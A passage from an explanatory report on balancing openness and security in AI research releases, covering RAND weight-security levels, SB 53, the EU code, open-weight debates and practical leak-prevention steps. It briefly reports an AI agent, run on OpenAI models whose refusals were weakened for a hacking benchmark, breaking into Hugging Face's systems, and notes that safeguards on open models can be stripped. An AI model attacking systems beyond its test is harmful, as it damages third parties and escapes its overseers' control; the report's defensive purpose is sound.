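The norms already include some exceptions for security. Under NeurIPS's code of ethics, researchers who release an artifact should provide what outsiders need to examine it, such as the weights, the code and the training settings, but they should also put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse. One suggested safeguard is to have users agree to a code of conduct before they get access.

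NeurIPS also gave reproduction more prestige in 2026 by making a long-running challenge, in which researchers repeat published experiments, an official part of the conference (*MLRC 2026*). The challenge's rules strongly recommend sharing code but don't require it.

### Preprints and fully open models

arXiv's demand for LaTeX source, set out in its *Submission Guidelines*, has more to do with preservation than with checking results. One reason, given in *Why Submit the TeX/LaTeX Source?*, is that converting a paper to a finished document loses the connections between its equations, labels and cross-references. Comments between co-authors do nothing for this purpose, so arXiv could serve its aims just as well with a cleaned source.

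Companies often call a model "open" when anyone can download its weights, but "open-weight" is more accurate if they keep the training data and code private. Some projects release much more than any conference requires. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published its Pythia models with their training data, their code and 154 checkpoints from each training run. The Allen Institute for AI does much the same with its OLMo models and also publishes training logs.

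Intermediate checkpoints let outsiders study when a model learns a skill or memorizes a passage, which the finished weights can't show. An open-science project may publish a folder of them deliberately for this purpose, but the same folder is a leak if a company planned to release only the finished model. A scanner can't distinguish the two cases without information about what the publisher intended to release.

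### RAND's security levels

Most discussions of how to protect frontier weights use a scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level to match each:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
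| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

An insider at level 3 has much less money than a criminal group but already has access to the company's systems. RAND says a level 4 system can "likely" stop most of the attacks it is meant for, but says only that somebody could plausibly make that claim about a level 5 system.

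Level 2 already requires a company to keep weights on servers, never on laptops. In *Security*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker says that AI companies' weights are sometimes still on researchers' own machines, but expected this to become less common. If the speaker is right, some companies did not meet this basic requirement at the time. Outsiders can't check because companies don't publish their security levels.

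Later work has concentrated on Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of the scale. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach that level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins to turn SL5 into requirements for data centers, and aims to keep them usable for people who develop models.

RAND has also extended the scale from weights to methods. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts about protecting the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. The 2024 report listed 38 ways to steal weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The 2026 report lists 44 ways to obtain methods. Six are new, including drawing information out of employees in conversation.

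### Commitments and legal duties

Developers have made their own commitments. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stricter protections for model weights, including a requirement that two people authorize access and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

The second measure, a limit on transfer speed, relies on the weights being large. At 10 megabytes per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 56 hours, which gives the company time to notice. A 20-kilobyte page of notes on how to train the model would take two thousandths of a second, and an access token even less. The limit therefore does little to stop leaks of methods or credentials.

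California turned part of this into law with SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). This wording could cover an employee's accidental upload as well as theft. Developers must update the framework at least once a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025).

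California's SB 53 requires developers to describe their security practices, but it doesn't require any particular level of security. Developers may also redact the published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Some redaction is sensible because a full description would help attackers, but it leaves readers unable to judge whether the protections are adequate. Under the law as enacted, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but unauthorized access to model weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that exposed its weights for an hour and then took them down might not have to report it.

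The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its security chapter agree to protect the weights of their most capable models against theft and unauthorized release until they publish the weights or securely delete them. The commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

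### Where the two sets of rules conflict

California and EU rules protect unreleased weights. The conferences ask for artifacts behind work that authors have chosen to publish, and none requires a company to release a frontier model's weights. Once a company has released a model on purpose, it has no reason to keep those weights secret, though it still has to stop strangers from altering the official copy. The two sets of rules are therefore compatible for weights on paper, and the problems come from how people work.

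The same staff often handle public and private models, sometimes through the same accounts and storage. The token that Wiz found in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models, and Microsoft's download link gave access to its researchers' backups as well as their public models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the experts considered exposed credentials and badly configured systems feasible routes of attack even for amateurs, the attackers with at most $1,000. A company could spend heavily on stopping foreign intelligence services and still lose a model this way.

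Deadlines make mistakes more likely. For the 2026 datasets track, NeurIPS required the final paper, data and code by 6 May. A group like the Frisian project would have been finishing its paper, uploading its recordings and removing the authors' names from everything in the same few days. NeurIPS may remove a paper if its dataset later changes in a way that invalidates the reviews. Deleting a spreadsheet of phone numbers shouldn't count as such a change, but a worried student might put off deleting it to ask first.

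Anonymous review adds another risk. NeurIPS suggests that authors create an anonymous account on the hosting site to hide their identity from reviewers. If a company's researcher does this, the new account is outside the company's organization there, so the company's token rules don't apply to it. For restricted datasets, NeurIPS suggests creating an account with permission to view the data and giving reviewers the login details. This is safe if the account opens only that dataset, but a hurried author who shares an existing account instead may give reviewers access to much more.

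Some artifacts also become public before the authors know whether their paper has been accepted. NeurIPS accepts private preview links from two of its preferred hosting sites, Kaggle and Harvard Dataverse, but it requires datasets on Hugging Face to be public at submission. In 2026, a dataset on Hugging Face had been public for 141 days when authors learned the decision on 24 September. Authors who want more time to check their files before release can use a site with private links.

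Openness and security are harder to reconcile for methods than for weights, because a good paper explains exactly what a company may want to hide. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, or reduce it by a factor of about 2.8 per year. A competitor who learns the methods can use them in every later model, whereas stolen weights provide only one model.

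The training logs that the Allen Institute publishes can reveal some of these methods. Conference talks and casual conversations can too, and the experts were especially worried about both. For companies that want to protect methods at level 4, the RAND report lists reviews of publications, limits on foreign travel and a ban on AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. At level 5 it adds on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work on the protected methods, and few academics would associate restrictions like these with research.

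RAND doesn't say which methods companies should protect, and its own example shows why the choice is hard. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A company that kept this method secret would have had an advantage in every model it made. Researchers published it in 2017, and developers across the field then used it to make models more helpful and better behaved.

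### How well openness works

Outside researchers can examine an open artifact without the owner's permission. This let them count live keys in Hugging Face's datasets, passport photos in CommonPool and passwords in arXiv's source files. They cannot do the same for the private training data of the leading companies.

Open weights can also help defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI found that the agent had been running on OpenAI's own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI was testing them on a hacking benchmark and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks for the test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards interfered. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

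This is a good argument for letting defenders use capable models without heavy restrictions, but a weaker one for publishing weights, since an American company could have given Hugging Face access to a less restricted model through its own servers. But that would have required an agreement, and Hugging Face needed help during an attack. A company that runs an open model on its own machines also doesn't have to send another firm the credentials an intruder has accessed.

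The evidence that openness gets leaks fixed is mixed. Microsoft's link was public for almost three years before Wiz reported it. In The Stack v3, half of the credentials that still worked had been public for more than two years. When decoy keys were posted on GitHub, strangers tried them within minutes. Outside researchers are good at showing how common a problem is, but they usually find leaks too late to stop the first misuse. Revoking a key still helps at that point, but finding leaked weights two years later achieves almost nothing.

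Openness can also help attackers before users are protected. Developers of the Firefox browser publish security fixes in its source code, where anyone can read them, before the update reaches users. In October 2026, a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases.

### How much secrecy protects

The argument for secrecy is that weights can't be recalled once they have leaked. No accident is known to have exposed the weights of a leading closed model, whereas people who received LLaMA under Meta's terms, or got around those terms, spread its weights within a week. This record favors secrecy, but it doesn't prove that closed companies are careful, because the size of the weights also makes accidents less likely.

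Closed companies still leak material through ordinary publishing systems. Anthropic exposed Claude Code's source through a software package and a draft about Mythos through its website. Even a secretive company needs a website and has to ship software, so keeping weights away from those systems is more useful than a general culture of secrecy.

How long secrecy can keep a capability from others depends on how quickly open models catch up. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Some other estimates are longer. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, compared that model with earlier closed ones. The LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks.

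| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall score, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |

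The difference between the last two rows suggests that public benchmarks overstate the abilities of open models, perhaps because their developers can train them on the questions. The post is also older than the other estimates, so it doesn't show that the current gap is eight months. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, longer than its overall average.

A gap of a few months means secrecy delays the spread of a capability but doesn't prevent it. The delay can still be worth a lot. If a new model is unusually good at finding security flaws, software companies can use it to find and fix their flaws in the few months before everyone has a similar model.

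The published estimates also understate what a leak could give away, because they compare only models the public can use. Suppose a company finishes a model two months before release, and open models are four months behind public closed ones. If the weights leaked on the day the company finished, outsiders would have that capability about six months early. The model that attacked Hugging Face with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that companies run stronger models internally than they sell. This supports California's and the EU's focus on unreleased weights.

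The gap also depends partly on secrecy. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 on the answers of two American models. Z.ai didn't comment, and the claim is unproven. If it is right, a competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, and protecting the weights delays competitors less than it appears to. If open developers also had the weights and methods, they would presumably catch up even faster.

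The EU's code exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. If open models trail closed ones by only a few months, the commitment to protect a closed model could lapse that soon after its release. This is reasonable if the open model can do everything the closed one can, but a single overall score can't establish that, because the closed model may still be better at something dangerous.

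### Staged access

Developers can compromise between publishing a model and keeping it to themselves by giving it to a few people first and adding more as they learn about the risks. NeurIPS makes a similar compromise by allowing gated medical data, and ICLR does so by letting authors show code only to reviewers.

How well staged access has worked depends on what the developer hands over. Meta and Mistral gave out copies of LLaMA and Miqu and couldn't get them back once they leaked. Anthropic kept Mythos on servers, so it could shut out the outsiders who gained access. If a leak would do lasting harm, the developer should provide access through its own servers instead of giving out copies.

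Under this arrangement, researchers can send the model questions, but they can't look inside it or retrain it unless the developer provides a way. If the developer changes or withdraws the model, nobody can repeat their experiments. The developer also decides which users to trust, and it may favor large customers over academics who criticize it.

### Changes in what laboratories publish

Companies have become more selective about what they publish since 2025, although the evidence consists of individual decisions and nobody has counted what they withhold. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had started to delay some generative AI papers by six months and had made it harder to get approval to publish. RAND's report recommends publication reviews only for level 4, so DeepMind was using one of the stricter measures for protecting methods before the report came out.

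In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, while keeping its strongest models closed. Many companies now decide model by model whether to release weights, so their staff work with both weights intended for the public and weights that should stay inside the company. This makes it more important to use separate accounts and storage for each.

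Some developers known for open weights have become more cautious. In August 2026, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find security flaws, and it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws. Axios also reports that some American companies were slowing their releases because of security risks.

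However, companies have to publish more about risk. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time of its release. The report must include details such as the model's intended uses. The public may therefore learn more about what a model is for but less about how its developer built it. Each report is also another document that could go online early.

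### The American debate on open weights

In the summer of 2026 the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI, and the attack on Hugging Face intensified the debate, according to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI*. People who favor restrictions point out that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and retrain it for hacking. GLM-5.2 made this concern more pressing because two security companies found it about as good as leading American models at some cybersecurity tasks. CAISI rated its hacking abilities lower, as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

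Both sides of the debate over open weights can cite the attack on Hugging Face. A closed American model carried it out, so keeping weights private didn't prevent the harm. But OpenAI had weakened that model's safeguards for a test, and anyone can do the same to an open model. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American company used a Chinese model to defend itself against the American one.

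A ban on open-weight models would be hard to enforce against the ones its supporters worry about most. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, and people outside the United States could keep publishing and copying such models. A ban would also leave an American company in Hugging Face's position with fewer legal models to use.

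A ban could still slow the spread of future models if China agreed to similar limits. California's legislature was more cautious about models behind the frontier. It acknowledged in its SB 53 findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that such models may one day pose serious catastrophic risks and that the state may then need further laws.

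## Release practices that reduce exposure

A laboratory can make leaks less likely by changing how it prepares a release. Suppose a company laboratory plans to publish a small speech-recognition model, the dataset behind it, an analysis notebook, and a demo. It also has a much larger model whose weights it wants to keep private.

Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing laboratories that adopt safer release practices with those that don't. Most of the evidence comes from asking whether a particular measure would have stopped a known leak. This evidence is fairly convincing for measures that remove access altogether, such as separate storage, and less so for measures that depend on someone being attentive.

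### Before work starts

The laboratory should open a cloud storage account only for public files. If someone then creates a download link that grants too much access, the link opens only files that are already public. Wiz recommends this because it would have kept the backups in Microsoft's case private. The laboratory has to pay for a second copy of the dataset and manage another account, but this costs little compared with training a model.

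Separate accounts also make private files easier to protect. *ACCT.08*, a guideline from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends blocking public access for a whole account if it doesn't need a public bucket. The laboratory couldn't use this setting on an account that mixed public and private files. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access now supports organization-level enforcement* (2025), a company can block public access to many accounts with one policy, which new accounts inherit. The laboratory could apply this policy to every account except the public one.

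This setting doesn't stop someone who has a working key, like those that Ayrey found in public datasets, so the laboratory also has to limit what each credential can do. A broad token works for every Hugging Face organization its owner belongs to, even if the laboratory keeps its public and private models in separate organizations. A fine-grained token for the small model's repository wouldn't open the private models. Administrators on paid plans can require fine-grained tokens, and Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* explains that they can also see which tokens are unused or overdue for replacement.

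On Azure, the laboratory can prevent staff from making account-wide links. Wiz suggests removing their permission to read the account keys, then replacing the keys so that existing links stop working. Staff can still make links that expire within a week. The best time to do this is before a project starts, because replacing the keys breaks any program that uses them.

A laboratory can upload files using the short-lived tokens that Hugging Face gives to automated jobs. According to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, each token lasts about an hour and works for one repository. Someone could still misuse a leaked token within that hour, since strangers have tried decoy keys within minutes of their appearing on GitHub.

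The setup seems manageable for most projects. PyPI (2025) reported that about 45,000 Python projects had set up the same method, though this doesn't show that it reduces leaks. Docker (2026) now offers the method for uploading container images, but only to organizations with certain paid plans and to open-source projects that Docker sponsors. Attackers can also target the automated job. PyPI warns that a weakness in the job can be as bad as a stolen credential, so the laboratory has to restrict who can edit it.

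### Preparing the files

The laboratory should build the release in an empty folder and copy in only the files on a written list. For the model, the list might be:

```text
README.md
config.json
tokenizer.json
model.safetensors
```

If a laboratory releases only the files on a list, and someone forgets to list the configuration file, the model won't load and a tester will notice. If the laboratory instead lists the files to leave out, and someone forgets an early checkpoint, the checkpoint goes online and everything appears to work. The list of files to release should name each file, because a rule such as "every file ending in .safetensors" could let in all the checkpoints.

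A list of permitted files would have kept the source map out of Claude Code's package, and probably the parent directory out of Nvidia's upload. The list takes little work after the first release, since the next model usually needs the same kinds of file. But it doesn't prevent exposure of sensitive content inside the permitted files. Most of the API tokens in arXiv's paper sources, for example, were in files that the papers used.

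Clearing the notebook's output removes only printed keys, so the laboratory also has to keep keys out of the code. The guest post on GitGuardian's blog compares ways to do this. Python can prompt for the key each time the cell runs, which keeps it out of the notebook but becomes tiresome if someone runs the cell dozens of times. A separate key file is more convenient, provided it stays out of the repository. The post recommends a secret manager for larger teams. It also warns that Jupyter's automatic saving can leave keys in temporary files, which is another reason to copy only listed files.

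Clearing the output makes the notebook less useful, because readers have to run the code to see the results. The laboratory could keep the figures and tables and delete everything else, but someone would then have to check what remains.

If there is a paper, its source files need cleaning too. Pennekamp and colleagues report that their tool, ALC-NG, deals with 90% of the hidden-information problems they studied, though authors still have to compare the PDFs afterwards. Photos and recordings in a dataset can also carry metadata, such as where they were made. Some of it may be useful for research, so the laboratory should copy the fields it needs into a table before deleting the rest.

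Finally, the laboratory should create a new code repository from the clean folder instead of making its working repository public. The new repository's history starts with the listed files, so it doesn't include keys that someone deleted from the working repository earlier. It must not be a fork of the working repository, because GitHub stores a repository's commits together with those of its forks.

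When a laboratory releases code in a new repository, outsiders lose the code's development history, which can help them find when a bug appeared or see who wrote what. The laboratory can keep the old repository private for its own use. Wiz and Truffle Security both found working keys in deleted forks, which is strong evidence for starting afresh. A new repository also avoids a gap in GitHub's checks, which don't block a secret if GitHub has already raised an alert about it in the same repository.

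### Checks before publication

Ayrey calls scanning a dataset before publication the cheapest step in the process. The laboratory should scan the finished folder on its own computers, because Hugging Face scans files only after someone uploads them. The scan has to include the contents of archives, the metadata of images, and every layer of the demo's container image.

The laboratory should also scan what it has already published. Truffle Security's scanner can search a group's Hugging Face repositories, including discussions and proposed changes. Hugging Face's chief technology officer has contributed code for searching storage buckets. GitHub gives organizations on its paid Team and Enterprise plans a free report on leaked secrets in their code.

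A scan isn't enough, because even good scanners miss some secrets and none of them will object to an unreleased checkpoint.

Someone should then open the release while logged out, preferably on a computer that has none of the laboratory's credentials. Besides checking that the download works, the tester should try to list other folders, open earlier versions and upload a file, since Microsoft's link would have passed a test of the download alone. Staying logged out matters because people can be wrong about what is private. GitHub (2025) says that users often misunderstand its "secret" gists, which anyone with the address can read.

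Automatic checks can catch some accidental exposures. AWS offers a free check that notifies owners when their storage buckets are open to the public. It wouldn't catch a mistake like Microsoft's, in which a link gave access to private storage.

The developer should check the demo's log separately: use the demo, cause an error on purpose, perhaps by submitting an empty recording, and then read the log for keys.

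A colleague who didn't prepare the release should approve it after checking the list of files, the permissions on each link, and whether the model has passed any required tests. GitHub can enforce this step by making a publishing job wait for manual approval, according to the manual for xcookie, a Python project.

When GitHub blocks an upload because it has flagged a key, anyone who can edit the repository can by default override the block by choosing a reason, such as "I'll fix it later", according to GitHub's *What is push protection?* An organization can instead require approval from designated reviewers.

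The evidence for having a second person approve a release is weaker than the evidence for separate storage or a new repository. A colleague with a checklist would probably have noticed that WizardLM 2 hadn't had its toxicity test. But reviewers make mistakes, and Microsoft dismissed a correct warning about its storage link as a false positive. Approval also takes up a colleague's time just before a deadline. A second person is most useful for catching problems that a secret scanner can't recognize, such as a column of phone numbers or the wrong checkpoint under the right file name.

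### After publication

Warnings about leaked keys should go to an address that several people read, since the person who uploaded the files may be on holiday or have left. The laboratory can't rely on others to revoke its keys. GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners* explains that GitHub reports some leaked keys to the companies that issued them, but each company decides what to do. If a credential has two parts, GitHub reports it only when both are in the same file.

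The laboratory should also publish a contact address for security reports in the repository and on the model card. This takes little effort, but somebody has to answer the reports, and many of the AI companies that Wiz contacted did not reply.

The laboratory should practice revoking a key before one leaks. It can create a harmless token, treat it as leaked, and time how long it takes to disable it and get every program that uses it running again. Even CISA, a security agency, was slow to revoke its exposed cloud keys.

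In a rehearsal, a team would find that when an administrator revokes a member's Hugging Face token, the token loses access to the organization but keeps working elsewhere. To disable it completely, someone has to submit it to Hugging Face's public revocation service. GitHub has a similar service that accepts up to 1,000 tokens at a time and emails their owners (GitHub, 2025). The team should also practice checking who has used a credential, which on Azure is possible only if logging was already on.

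Deleting a demo can put people at risk if other websites still embed it, because a stranger may be able to take over its web address. Gu and colleagues found nine websites that still embedded deleted Hugging Face demos whose addresses could have been taken over. Anyone who did so might have received visitors' recordings or passwords. A laboratory that deletes a demo should also ask other websites to remove it.

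### Which leaks would still get through

The laboratory could make any of these mistakes in its release:

| Mistake | Measure that would stop it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset link also opens the storage account that holds the unreleased weights | Separate storage account | A private file that someone copies into the public account |
| The model folder contains early checkpoints | List of permitted files | The wrong checkpoint under the right name |
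| The notebook's output contains a key | Clearing the output | A key that someone typed into a cell, if the scanner misses it |
| An old commit contains a key | New repository | A copy that is already public |
| A layer of the demo's container image contains a key | Scanning every layer | A key in a format the scanner doesn't know |
| The demo prints a key in its log | Reading the log after a test | A key that appears only after a rare error |
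| The upload token leaks | One-hour token for one repository | Misuse within the hour |
| The dataset includes phone numbers | Second person | Details that identify someone only in combination |
| The model goes online before a required test | Second person | A harmful behavior that the test doesn't cover |

Several of these measures overlap, so a failure in one doesn't always cause a leak. If someone forgets to clear the notebook's output, the scanner may still find the key in it. The laboratory has less protection against publishing the wrong checkpoint, because only a person who knows the models is likely to notice the mistake.

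Leaks can also happen independently of the release. An employee might put a key in a personal repository that the laboratory doesn't scan, or an intruder might break into the platform, as happened to Hugging Face in 2024 and 2026, according to SecurityWeek and Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026). The laboratory should therefore not store the larger model on the hub, even in a private repository, so that a leaked Hugging Face token can't expose its weights.

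### Gated, staged and immediate release

The laboratory also has to decide who gets the files first. It can choose an immediate, gated or staged release:

| | Immediate | Gated | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the files first | Anyone | People who apply or accept the terms | A few chosen people |
| Chance to fix a mistake before it spreads | Very small | Better if few people have access | Good until the next stage |
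| Can the laboratory contact everyone with a copy? | No | Usually, unless someone reposts the files | Usually, during the early stages |
| Can recipients repost the files? | Yes | Yes, even if the terms forbid it | Yes, if they receive copies |

Gating and staging limit how many people copy a mistake before somebody notices it, but they don't remove mistakes from the files. Limiting copies matters little for a key, which the laboratory can revoke, but it can matter a great deal for personal data or weights.

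Gating does little to stop someone who intends to repost the files, as the LLaMA leak showed, but it is more useful after an accidental exposure. If the laboratory finds phone numbers in a gated dataset that 40 people have downloaded, it can ask all 40 to delete their copies. It should also ask about copies on other servers, because an automated job can read gated repositories that the job's owner can access, as Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) explains.

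A staged release gives the laboratory time to finish its checks. If Microsoft had shown WizardLM 2 to a few colleagues for a day before releasing it, one of them might have asked about the missing test. However, staging delays the full release, and early recipients may leak the files, as happened with Miqu, unless they can use the model only on the laboratory's servers.

Immediate release lets more people use the work and look for errors in it from the first day. That is probably better than a delay for the notebook and code, as long as the laboratory has checked them. The small model could go to a few outside testers for a week and then to everyone. Gating makes the most sense for the recordings because they contain real people's voices, which the laboratory can't replace after a leak.

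### What only platforms can do

These checks protect only people who carry them out. Platforms can protect everyone else by changing what happens by default.

The most direct measure is to block uploads that contain keys. In early 2024, GitHub began doing this by default for public repositories. It had detected more than a million leaked secrets there in the first eight weeks of the year, according to GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024). The block also covers files people upload through the website and changes AI agents make through GitHub's MCP server.

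GitGuardian's count for 2025 shows that many secrets still get through, probably because many have no recognizable format and users can override the block. GitHub raises an alert about an override only if the repository has its own protection turned on. GitHub's *Secret scanning and push protection are enabled by default on new* (2024) announced this protection as the default for new public repositories in personal accounts but not in organizations, so a laboratory with an organization account should check the setting.

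Hugging Face describes only emailing the owner about exposed keys, not blocking the upload. It could block only uploads that contain keys it has confirmed are working, which would cause few false alarms. This would delay large uploads, and the makers of some code datasets would have to remove thousands of live keys first. That is reasonable to ask, since each key they leave in can spread to many other datasets.

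Platforms can also hide stored secrets in logs, as GitHub does. Gu and colleagues recommend both doing this and never showing logs to ordinary users. Both measures are necessary because a program can print a key in an altered form that the platform doesn't recognize.

Automatic revocation needs cooperation between companies because a platform that finds another company's key can't disable it. Ayrey therefore urges providers to accept bulk reports of leaked keys. Hugging Face could also automatically revoke its own leaked tokens for all users, not just Enterprise customers.

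Private defaults protect files when nobody has thought about who should see them. AWS (2023) made all new storage buckets block public access unless the owner changes the setting, though older buckets don't get this protection automatically. A private default in Anthropic's website system would have kept its draft about Mythos from going online.

On other platforms, organizations may have to pay for this protection. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* describes a setting, available only on paid plans, that makes an organization's new repositories private by default. Any GitHub organization can restrict its members to creating public repositories, but only those on the Enterprise Cloud plan can restrict them to private ones. Offering the private restriction for free would make more sense for preventing leaks.

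### What a small group should do first

A university group may reasonably object that it has no security staff and that its students already have too much to do before a deadline. The full procedure suits a company with valuable weights better than a group like the Frisian project's, which plans to publish its finished model anyway.

Scanning is worth the time even for a small group. GitHub's *Push protection is generally available, and free for all public repositories* (2023) reports that blocking uploads had prevented 17,000 potential leaks and saved more than 95,000 hours of work, or about 5.6 hours per leak. GitGuardian found secrets in 5.6% of public repositories. If those two figures applied to the group's releases, a scanner that caught every secret would save an average of 19 minutes per release:

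5.6% × 5.6 hours ≈ 0.31 hours ≈ 19 minutes

A scanner that caught half of leaked keys would save about nine minutes. The estimate is rough, because GitHub promotes this feature and GitGuardian's figure isn't specific to research. But a scan that takes someone ten minutes would save nearly that much time, even without counting the damage a thief could do with the key.

The list of permitted files probably prevents the most exposure for the effort it takes. If the student had copied only listed files into a new public bucket and a new model folder, the volunteers' phone numbers, the laptop backup and the early checkpoints would all have stayed private. A scan might then have found the translation key in the notebook and would very likely have found the Hugging Face token in the model card. If the scan had missed the token, making it fine-grained would have limited the damage. All of these measures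 are possible with free software and a free account.

Two of the student's mistakes would remain: the key in the demo's log and the co-authors' comments in the paper source. The student can find the key by reading the log once after testing the demo and remove the comments with a cleaning tool.

The group doesn't need approval rules for tokens, and its rehearsal can simply be making sure that two people know how to revoke one. But a second person should still review any dataset that contains information about volunteers. A colleague who spends half an hour looking through the spreadsheet columns and listening to a few recordings may notice a name or phone number that a secret scanner would miss.
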